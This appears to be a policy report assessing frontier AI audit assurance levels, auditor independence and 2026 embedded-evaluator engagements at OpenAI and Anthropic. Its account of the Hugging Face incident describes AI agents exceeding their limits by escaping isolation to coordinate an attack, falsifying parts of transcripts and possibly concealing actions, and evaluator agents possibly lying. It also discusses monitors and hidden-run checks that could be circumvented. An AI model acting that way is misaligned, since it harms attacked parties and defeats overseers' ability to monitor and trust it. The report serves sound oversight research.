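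Brundage and colleagues cite two accounting standards as precedents, the IAASB's ISA 705 and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's AS 3105, which cover reports in which an auditor cannot give a clean opinion. These precedents are rather mild, because a financial auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence normally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, rather than concluding that the accounts are false.

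Nuclear non-proliferation provides a stronger precedent. Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate there can be presumed to indicate a real violation, and that an agreement could also make refusal a violation in itself. Making refusal a violation would probably work best for audits of AI companies, because the auditors would not have to guess what was in a data hall they couldn't enter, and the company would gain nothing by keeping them out.

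### "Treaty-grade" confirmation

Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-4 should provide "treaty-grade" confirmation of a company's risks. The phrase refers to arms control, where a state that keeps an agreement may be at a serious disadvantage if its rival secretly breaks it. Brundage and colleagues draw on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's research on this problem, and cite studies of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

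Baker and colleagues developed their four claims from a framework that the IAEA uses. Inspectors in both fields have to confirm that a declaration is accurate and that nothing is missing from it. Much remains to be done in AI verification, which has attracted serious attention only since 2023, whereas nuclear inspectors have had decades to refine their methods. AI auditors also have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work on the same chips, often from signals that reveal very little about the content of the work.

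Arms-control researchers also describe a transparency-security trade-off, in which the information that would reassure one side is often information that the other must protect. This leads to an objection to AAL-3 and AAL-4, under which outsiders would read staff messages about safety, monitor data centres continuously, enter buildings with little warning, and pay employees to inform on their employer. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it. If the company could still deceive its auditors, the intrusion might seem hard to justify.

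Some of the intrusion is avoidable. Baker and colleagues want to monitor only large-scale computing, which would leave most companies and researchers alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. Data sent out through a diode could regularly confirm that a data centre was still running an audited model and not training a new one, without letting anyone outside send commands in. These measures protect a company's technical secrets better than its staff's privacy, because no comparable device exists for interviews and private messages.

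Brundage and colleagues concede that no verification can give an absolute guarantee, but maintain that at AAL-4 the remaining sources of error are "very tightly circumscribed". This is a reasonable goal for AAL-4, because an auditor who can show that any hidden run was smaller than 10²⁵ operations has learned something valuable, even if some doubt remains. But there is little evidence so far that AAL-4 will achieve it. The best results come from a single chip, simulated data centres and proofs about models much smaller than those at the frontier. Baker and colleagues, who include Miles Brundage, expect that people will probably be able to circumvent the technical checks until research progresses substantially.

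The claim is also much stronger for large training runs than for small ones. The AAL-4 sample conclusion concerns "restrictions on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities", and fine-tuning can require very little computing power. A fine-tuning run of 10²² operations would be about 0.003% of the total in the earlier example, far too little to stand out in the accounts. To rule out such a run, auditors would need reliable evidence of what individual chips were doing, which would have to come from the attestation, network monitoring and chip-level sensors that are still at an early stage.

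## How independent must the auditor be at each level?

Access and monitoring are of little use if auditors do not report what they find. An auditor who hopes to win next year's contract may describe a serious fault as minor, or stop investigating once the results become awkward. Brundage and colleagues therefore require more independence at each higher AAL.

The demands have to rise because the same bias does more damage to a thorough audit than to a superficial one. In the earlier example, a clean result from an audit that detects a dangerous ability half the time reduced a reader's estimate from 20% to about 11%. With an audit that detects it 95% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 1%. Now suppose that an auditor who finds the ability leaves it out of the report one time in five. A dangerous model's chance of a clean report rises from 50% to 60% in the first audit, and from 5%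 to 24% in the second. After a clean report, the reader's estimates should be:

- **Less thorough audit:** (0.2 × 0.60) / (0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8) ≈ 13%
- **More thorough audit:** (0.2 × 0.24) / (0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8) ≈ 6%

In these illustrative figures, the bias barely changes the value of the weaker audit but more than quadruples the risk that remains after the stronger one.

### The rules from AAL-1 to AAL-4

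| Level | Who audits | Independence rules |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One evaluation organisation or a small team | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| AAL-2 | One or more accredited organisations, perhaps with subcontractors | Cooling-off periods; varied revenue; disclosed terms of engagement |
| AAL-3 | Several accredited auditors, engaged for years | Stricter financial disclosure; payment from a source other than the audited company; an oversight body that reads unredacted reports and can inspect the audit |
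| AAL-4 | Several independently selected teams, with accredited lead auditors and many subcontractors | No shared dependencies between teams; probably government involvement; possibly security clearances and representatives of several countries |

At AAL-1, an auditor who owns shares in the company discloses this but may keep them, so the financial pressure remains and readers have to guess how much it affected the findings. Brundage and colleagues also say that, as general rules, an auditor's pay should never depend on the result, lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit, and audit firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting. But they call the requirements at AAL-1 "lighter" without explaining which of these rules an AAL-1 auditor may skip.

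The cooling-off periods at AAL-2 reduce conflicts of interest by making people wait before they move between the auditor and the company, in either direction. An auditor who expects a job offer from the company has a reason to please it, and a former employee who becomes an auditor may have to judge the work of friends. Brundage and colleagues do not say how long the wait should last.

An audit firm can more easily risk losing a client if its revenue comes from varied sources. In financial auditing, a client typically may threaten a firm's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. A firm that worked only for frontier developers and earned the same from each would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, or 11 to keep each below 10%. Few firms could find that many clients at the frontier, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI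 may have to be higher. Alternatively, the firm could take on clients outside frontier AI.

Disclosing the terms of an audit makes it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor, such as one who will accept a very narrow scope or let the company block publication. OpenAI took a step towards disclosure in December 2025, when it published excerpts from its testing agreements.

Even an auditor with a fixed fee may believe that future work depends on favourable findings, so at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor. The oversight body discourages companies from removing embarrassing passages from the public report, because it has read the original. It can also inspect the auditors' work, which gives them a reason to be thorough. Brundage and colleagues model the body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after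 the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere.

The separate teams at AAL-4 are a safeguard in case one of them has come under the company's influence. Government involvement would add legal force and access to national security information. But it could expose the auditors to political pressure, for instance if a government wanted a favourable report on a company it regarded as a national champion. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving several governments the power to appoint and remove the oversight body's board members, so that no single government can control it.

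### Independence in the other two schemes

The Access Levels do not measure independence. An evaluation would still reach AL3 if the developer gave white-box access, comprehensive information and enough time to a consultant who owned shares in the developer. A reader who sees only the Access Level can tell what the evaluators could have found, but not whether they were free to report it.

Homewood and colleagues discuss conflicts of interest but do not use independence to compare possible reviewers. The reviewers in their three approaches differ mainly in expertise, and in all three the company commissions the review and chooses the reviewer.

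In a separate discussion of misleading results, the paper warns that reviewers want to keep large clients, and that this pressure may be stronger for small firms, which get more of their revenue from each client. It advises companies to avoid reviewers who also sell them consulting or model evaluations. This advice is hard to reconcile with the paper's "more ambitious" approach, which adds an AI evaluation firm to the team. The paper counts such firms' existing relationships with developers as an advantage, but a firm that already evaluates the company's models for a fee has the conflict of interest this advice is meant to prevent.

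### When the client chooses and pays

Homewood and colleagues see one reason for optimism: companies tend to seek reputable auditors, so auditors have a reason to protect their reputations. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a strong reputation to protect. But Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that it also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. They add that research on financial auditing has found a systematic bias towards conclusions that suit management.

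Brundage and colleagues warn that competition for contracts can unconsciously bias auditors in the client's favour. Even an honest auditor may believe a weak explanation from a client that they would question from a stranger. Neither rules against bribery nor a promise to be objective would help with this.

The best-known experiment on the subject comes from environmental auditing, where it is easier to check whether the auditor told the truth. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to commission pollution audits, and normally chose and paid the auditors themselves. For two years, the researchers changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of plants:

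1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the ordinary rules, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

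This is strong evidence that the payment arrangement can affect what auditors report, but it does not show that changing the payer would be enough. The researchers changed selection, payment and checking together, so the effect of each is hard to isolate. AAL-3 includes outside payment and inspection of the auditors' work, but independent selection appears only at AAL-4. If a company at AAL-3 could still choose its auditor, the auditor would have a reason to please it even if someone else paid.

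An AI audit is also harder to check than a pollution reading. A second technician can measure the same chimney, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, which makes a biased judgement difficult to distinguish from a reasonable one. Brundage and colleagues propose tracking how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would at least show how much bias could go undetected.

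### Who else could pay?

To separate auditors from the companies they assess, Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, run by an independent non-profit, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million for the top companies, about what large American companies pay for their financial audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year, so even the smallest of these contributions could probably pay for one.

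The formula would work badly for developers that rent computing power from a cloud provider, because they have little capital spending of their own, however advanced their models are. Contributions would also be voluntary unless a law required them, so a company could threaten to leave after a harsh report. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to convene the founding members and provide the first money. The fund would therefore need firm rules to stop contributors from influencing its choice of assessors.

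Another proposal is to rotate assessors after a set period, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies, so that they don't come to depend on the company they assess. This could conflict with AAL-3, where the lead auditor stays for several years and presumably becomes better at noticing when something is wrong. A fixed term of several years would be a reasonable compromise.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers in an appendix. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate estimates of risk, but mainly for losses they would have to cover. Some insurers are moving to exclude AI-related harms from their policies. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to be most useful for the operational risks of using AI, and less useful for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Koivula and Tlaie also think these risks are difficult to insure because they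 are global and systemic, and that insurance would need support from strong liability laws.

A regulator could run a funding pool, which would free auditors from the company but might make them dependent on the government. Business customers in high-stakes sectors could pay instead. A hospital, for example, would want to know whether the product it bought was reliable, but would be less interested in a research model that the developer used only internally. An industry-wide levy could raise a lot of money from a small charge on each company, but if an industry body administered it, the companies might still influence which auditors it paid. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any of these funding arrangements, because there is little evidence about how well they work, but they want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

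### METR's terms at OpenAI

An evaluator can also refuse payment from the company. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate how the agents had behaved. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy.

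This met the payment rule for AAL-3, although the visit was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit. An evaluator can therefore be financially independent while seeing very little. OpenAI also had other kinds of influence, even though the investigators refused payment. According to Redwood Research, the agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. It excluded the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. Some limits were sensible, because three people could not have examined everything in six days. But it would have been useful for them to assess whether OpenAI had responded adequately.

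OpenAI could also redact the report. On the first page of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This is much better than silence about redactions, because a false statement would damage METR's reputation. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, which an oversight body with the full text could have checked.

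Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. The company could publish a summary, with the auditor attesting that it was fair. It could also correct factual errors in the draft, the auditor would document its objections, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions. These rules would prevent a company from secretly suppressing a report, but might not give the public more detail than METR's readers received.

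Even an evaluator who takes no money faces another pressure. Developers grant access voluntarily and choose who gets it, so they may not invite back an evaluator who publishes a damaging report. For an organisation that depends on access to the newest models, losing it could hurt as much as losing a client. Brundage and colleagues describe this pressure, but none of the rules for AAL-1 or AAL-2 removes it. Mandatory audits would reduce it, particularly if the company could not choose the auditor.

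### Staff who talk to auditors

Auditors also depend on employees willing to speak to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face case and linked their dismissals to contacts with outside evaluators.

According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak, who had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation, wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him, orally and without details, was the way he had communicated with METR. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing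 of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, and that she had previously needed this access for work and had been unable to get it removed.

OpenAI disputes that it punished anyone for raising concerns. In an October 9 statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what they had described in their open letter. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited people familiar with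 the matter who said the three were dismissed for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that, but did not want to argue the individual cases in public. METR declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

The dispute could make auditing harder whichever account is right. If OpenAI punished legitimate contact with evaluators, other employees have good reason to stay quiet. If the researchers did break the rules, cautious colleagues may still avoid permitted conversations because they do not know exactly where the limits are. Homewood and colleagues call this self-censorship and trace it to fear of retaliation, loyalty to colleagues, financial interests and worries about confidentiality agreements. They suggest private interviews, anonymous surveys, whistleblower protection and clear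 instructions about what staff may tell a reviewer.

The independence rules for the AALs concern the auditor and do little to protect employees. Brundage and colleagues list protected whistleblowing channels among the safeguards for the highest levels, but employees need protection by AAL-2, when auditors already depend on interviews across several departments. An audit contract could list the information that staff may share, and require the company to tell the oversight body before it disciplines anyone over contact with the auditors. The list would also protect the company, because an employee who shared anything else could not easily claim to have misunderstood what was allowed. OpenAI said on October 9 that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks, so it had an opportunity to include such terms.

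### A small pool of experts

Strict independence rules may leave too few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations specialising in frontier AI safety evaluations have only a few hundred full-time staff. Many other experts have worked for the developers and own shares in them, which they may not be able to sell quickly because many of the companies are private. If audits excluded all these people, the remaining auditors might be unable to recognise a badly designed test.

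Brundage and colleagues propose dividing the work so that the strictest rules apply to the people with the most influence. A lead auditor with no shares in the company would take responsibility for the whole audit, and could subcontract narrow technical tasks to recent employees of the company. Everyone on the team would disclose any shares they hold. Several organisations could also form a consortium. Brundage and colleagues also want to train academic researchers, who often have the technical skills and might welcome the extra income.

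Letting the lead auditor subcontract work to specialists could considerably enlarge the pool of people who can contribute, because a biosecurity specialist or penetration tester doesn't need to know how to run an entire audit. But the lead auditor must understand the specialists' work well enough to challenge it. If the only person who can interpret a result owns shares in the company, hiring them as a subcontractor does not remove the conflict of interest.

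A lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings. They cite Carcello and Li (2013), which compared financial audits in the United Kingdom before and after a rule that the partner in charge must sign the report personally. Several measures of audit quality improved after the change, but audit fees also rose.

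Subcontracting will help least at AAL-4, where the teams must have no shared dependencies. If three teams each need an expert on biological weapons, they need three different experts, preferably from different organisations. At the lower levels, one specialist could work for several lead auditors in turn.

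## Which levels can be carried out today?

By late 2026, outside evaluators could carry out AAL-1 audits, and a METR team was working inside Anthropic on terms that met several of the criteria for AAL-2. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits were not yet possible, partly for technical reasons and partly because of limits that companies chose to impose.

### What the proposers expected

Brundage and colleagues estimated when each level would be ready and what it would cost:

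| Level | Ready | Condition | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Already achievable, with early pilots done | None | $300,000 to $600,000 for a few weeks to a few months |
| AAL-2 | Early to mid-2026 | Investment in protecting intellectual property and standardising methods | $1 million or more for several months |
| AAL-3 | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Significant investment that begins soon | Several million dollars a year |
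| AAL-4 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Significant investment that begins soon | Several million dollars a year |

They thought that AAL-3 was at least very difficult at the time of writing and that AAL-4 was infeasible. An AAL-3 engagement typically lasts several years, so one might begin in early 2027 but could not be finished by then. They described the cost figures as loose estimates made "with very high uncertainty". Automation could lower the costs, but auditors might spend the savings on more computing power as the stakes rise.

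Under the standards that Charnock and colleagues attached to their levels, a company that followed leading practice could already offer AL2, while AL3 would require more than that.

The methods for AAL-2 were still not standardised by November 2026. Companies had begun to let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer for an extended period with continuing access. OpenAI acknowledged that no standards existed for this work, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic said much the same about evaluators' access, reporting and funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

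### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented engagement of 2026 is METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another during a cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let the three investigators examine seven questions, including which models had taken part, how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already published. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

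The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, which then invited them back twice. By August 16 they had a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and had spoken in some depth with nine researchers. They could query GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, without its cybersecurity filters, but not the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, so they had to ask the company for data.

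The investigators at OpenAI had less access than METR thought a thorough investigation needed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's requirements: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or environments, staff interviews, and the ability to search the training data for similar behaviour. The investigators got the interviews and nearly all the relevant transcripts, but they could not run the main model, and the agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training.

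The return visits greatly improved the evidence. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. From this, METR concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Auditors at the higher AALs need this kind of completeness check, but this team did one in an investigation shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit.

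The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents because there was too much material for anyone to read in full. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the agents under investigation, and METR could not rule out that they had lied about what they found.

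The three investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days through OpenAI's API, which OpenAI provided free. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues gave for an entire AAL-1 engagement. Few audits will involve so many transcripts, but AAL-1 could cost much more than the estimate if auditors have to examine the behaviour of large groups of agents.

METR published its report on August 26. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, while the private version contained more than 100. METR disclosed that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern had affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. This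 is unusually direct evidence that dependence on access can influence a report even when the company pays nothing for it.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised outside evaluators "employee-like access."

Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give such access to a team from METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team's six members have company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague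 who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits.

METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

Most other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Grading freedom to publish as well as access, as these tiers do, would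 be a useful addition to both of the January schemes. Anthropic has also hired Accenture, already a business partner, as an embedded evaluator.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI named four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
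- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks, from early December, examining the tests OpenAI uses to measure alignment after training.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will analyse model internals during training.

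The assessors will see material that outsiders rarely get. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and model versions from different stages of training, depending on what each assessment needs.

Even so, OpenAI had not fulfilled Altman's pledge by late November. The clearest evidence is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which states that the organisation's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the members of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Apollo's team can freely discuss their work only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's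 internal messages on Slack.

The work is also narrow. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is central to both a compliance review and an AAL-2 audit. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment was less extensive than METR had proposed.

OpenAI says that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors may ask to speak with employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI and Transluce have also agreed to plan a more complete assessment, with broader access, for early 2027. The first phase may therefore lead to something closer to what Altman promised.

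### Four engagements, criterion by criterion

The table compares the published terms of four engagements with the criteria for the AALs. The grades are an interpretation of those terms. Neither the companies nor the evaluators assigned them, and another reader might grade some cells differently.

| Criterion | METR on the Hugging Face attack | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
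|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Below AAL-1: six days | AAL-2 if it lasts for months | AAL-2: four months | AAL-1: six weeks |
| Access to systems | AAL-2 for logs; below AAL-1 for the main model | Probably AAL-2; no details of architecture | AAL-2 for training records; selected models only | AAL-1 for models; AAL-2 for documents |
| Access to the organisation | AAL-1: interviews with nine researchers | AAL-2, with some features of AAL-3 | AAL-1: approved staff only | AAL-1: approved researchers only |
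| Scope | No level: one incident | AAL-2: risks, incidents and practices | Narrower than AAL-2: one kind of risk | No level: one set of internal tests |
| Independence | AAL-1, but without payment from OpenAI | Partly AAL-2: published terms | Partly AAL-2: published terms and cooling-off periods | As for Apollo, and without payment from OpenAI |
| Publication (ungraded) | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions; no results about internal-only models |

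METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. It would qualify if the team stayed for months, reproduced some of Anthropic's own tests, and compared the company's decisions with its policies. It would not reach AAL-3, which allows an auditor to examine any system, process or decision, because Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture. Brundage and colleagues' forecast for AAL-2 was slightly too optimistic, since this access began only in October.

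The other three engagements reach AAL-2 on some criteria but not all. Transluce will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This committee belongs to the organisation under assessment, so it differs from the similar-looking oversight body at AAL-3, which should be able to inspect the audit on the public's behalf.

The Access Levels are no easier to apply. The Hugging Face investigation falls below AL1, because it was far shorter than 20 business days and the investigators could not query the main model. Transluce's six weeks are long enough, and its team can read raw chains of thought. However, AL1 also includes access to versions without safety training, which Transluce's published terms do not mention. Apollo will see relevant training data, some of which could count towards AL3, but its published access to models covers only selected versions.

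Goodfire's work comes closest to outside white-box access to a closed model. OpenAI calls the access "deep", but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes the details as vague. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may show that outsiders can examine the internals of a closed model, but it would not be an audit even if Goodfire had full AL3 access.

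### When the criteria point to different levels

These results support the objection that each AAL combines several criteria, and an audit can meet some without meeting others. The Hugging Face investigation was deep, short and narrow. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a far broader exercise earlier in the year, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, but the assessment window for all four was only four weeks.

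A single grade would describe either exercise badly. If an audit received the lowest grade it reached on any criterion, the Hugging Face investigation would have no level, even though METR learned more about the agents' behaviour than it could have from a few weeks of ordinary queries. If an audit received its highest grade, it could be rated as high assurance just because the auditor was unpaid. An average would be even worse, because a long audit does not make up for missing evidence.

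The criteria depend on one another, however, which is a good reason to combine them. Access to thousands of logs is of little use to an auditor who has no time to read them. At OpenAI, extra time also led to better access, because the investigators noticed gaps in the data on their early visits and asked for more. Until the third visit, they thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project rather than an agent, a mistake they would not have corrected if the investigation had ended after two days.

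Knowledge can also carry over from one engagement to the next. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had received some of the non-public evidence behind Anthropic's report through other collaborations. A grade for that review alone would understate what the reviewers knew. An evaluator without those relationships would also find it hard to repeat the work.

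Brundage and colleagues can partly answer the objection, because the access and durations they list are only typical. They also expect a mature system to combine periodic audits with reviews triggered by serious incidents, so an investigation like METR's could be one part of an AAL-3 audit. But an investigation that stands alone, as METR's did in August, still has no grade.

The objection is therefore strongest against giving narrow investigations a single grade. One grade is reasonable for an audit of a whole company, because weak evidence about any major part of the company could make the conclusion wrong. For an incident or a single set of tests, the evaluator should report each criterion separately. Transluce plans to do something similar by documenting its working conditions under AEF-1, the minimum standard for independent evaluations. Apollo Research has also secured the right to publicly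 explain the conditions and limits of its work.

### People, money and computing power

Even if companies offered AAL-2 access to everyone, few people would be available to use it. METR and Apollo Research each assigned six people to a single company. At that rate, covering the 12 companies that had published safety frameworks by May 2025 would take 72 people. Assigning three separate teams to each company, as AAL-4 might require, would take 216, a large share of the few hundred people who specialise in this work.

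METR's recent work illustrates this shortage. Besides working inside Anthropic and starting new assessments at OpenAI, METR published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September and reviews of two sections of Anthropic's risk report in October and November. Tom's Guide reported in October that METR was also investigating incidents at Anthropic. Meanwhile, one METR staff member and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

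Short, narrow work of this kind can evidently be useful. But if one organisation does so much of it, a mistake in its methods could affect the findings about several companies.

Funding is less of a constraint than it was. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If an AAL-3 audit cost $5 million a year per company, auditing all 12 companies would cost $60 million a year, so the commitments would cover slightly more than one year. But METR also intends to spend the money on other research, and one fundraising campaign is not a stable source of income. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators still need a viable business model.

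Large firms could add staff more quickly. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, although only some of this will go to evaluation. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. But large firms tend to have other business with the companies they would assess.

### Technical obstacles and refusals

Some of the remaining obstacles are technical, and even a company that wanted to give auditors everything would have to solve them. The methods for detecting hidden training runs have not yet been convincingly tested at the scale of a frontier developer. Although OpenAI cooperated, the transcripts lacked timestamps for individual actions, and the company said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

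Other limits are a matter of choice. Anthropic lets six outsiders talk to its staff much as colleagues would, while OpenAI requires Apollo's team to involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee not on the approved list. The two companies do similar work and have similar secrets to protect, so technology is unlikely to explain the difference.

The negotiations over publication support the same conclusion. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. If so, its managers had changed their minds about the risk of publication, since no new technology had made it safer in those weeks.

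The fear of leaks is at least partly justified, though. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator with a company's computers and access to its internal systems would be a much more valuable target.

A refusal may also have several causes at once. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Engineers might remove the technical obstacles with better tools and reduce the security risks with safer ways to share data. Concerns about IP depend largely on how much the company is willing to trust the evaluator.

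Transluce plans to report which requests for access OpenAI approved, which it declined and how those decisions affected the conclusions. If OpenAI also gave a reason for each refusal, researchers could tell which obstacles better technology might remove and which would require OpenAI to change its policy.

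## Which level should apply to which degree of risk?

The proposers answer this question only briefly. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Charnock and colleagues suggest when each of their Access Levels might suit a particular model. Neither group matches its levels to specific risks, and both call for more work on the question.

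### Closeness to the frontier

Brundage and colleagues suggest that "the most advanced" developers could be, for example, companies that produced an AI system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the state of the art at the time. If a company finished a model in March that was two months behind the state of the art, it would stay in this group until the following March, even if its rivals had moved far ahead by the summer. A company whose best recent system was six months behind would still be a frontier developer, but only the AAL-1 minimum would apply to it.

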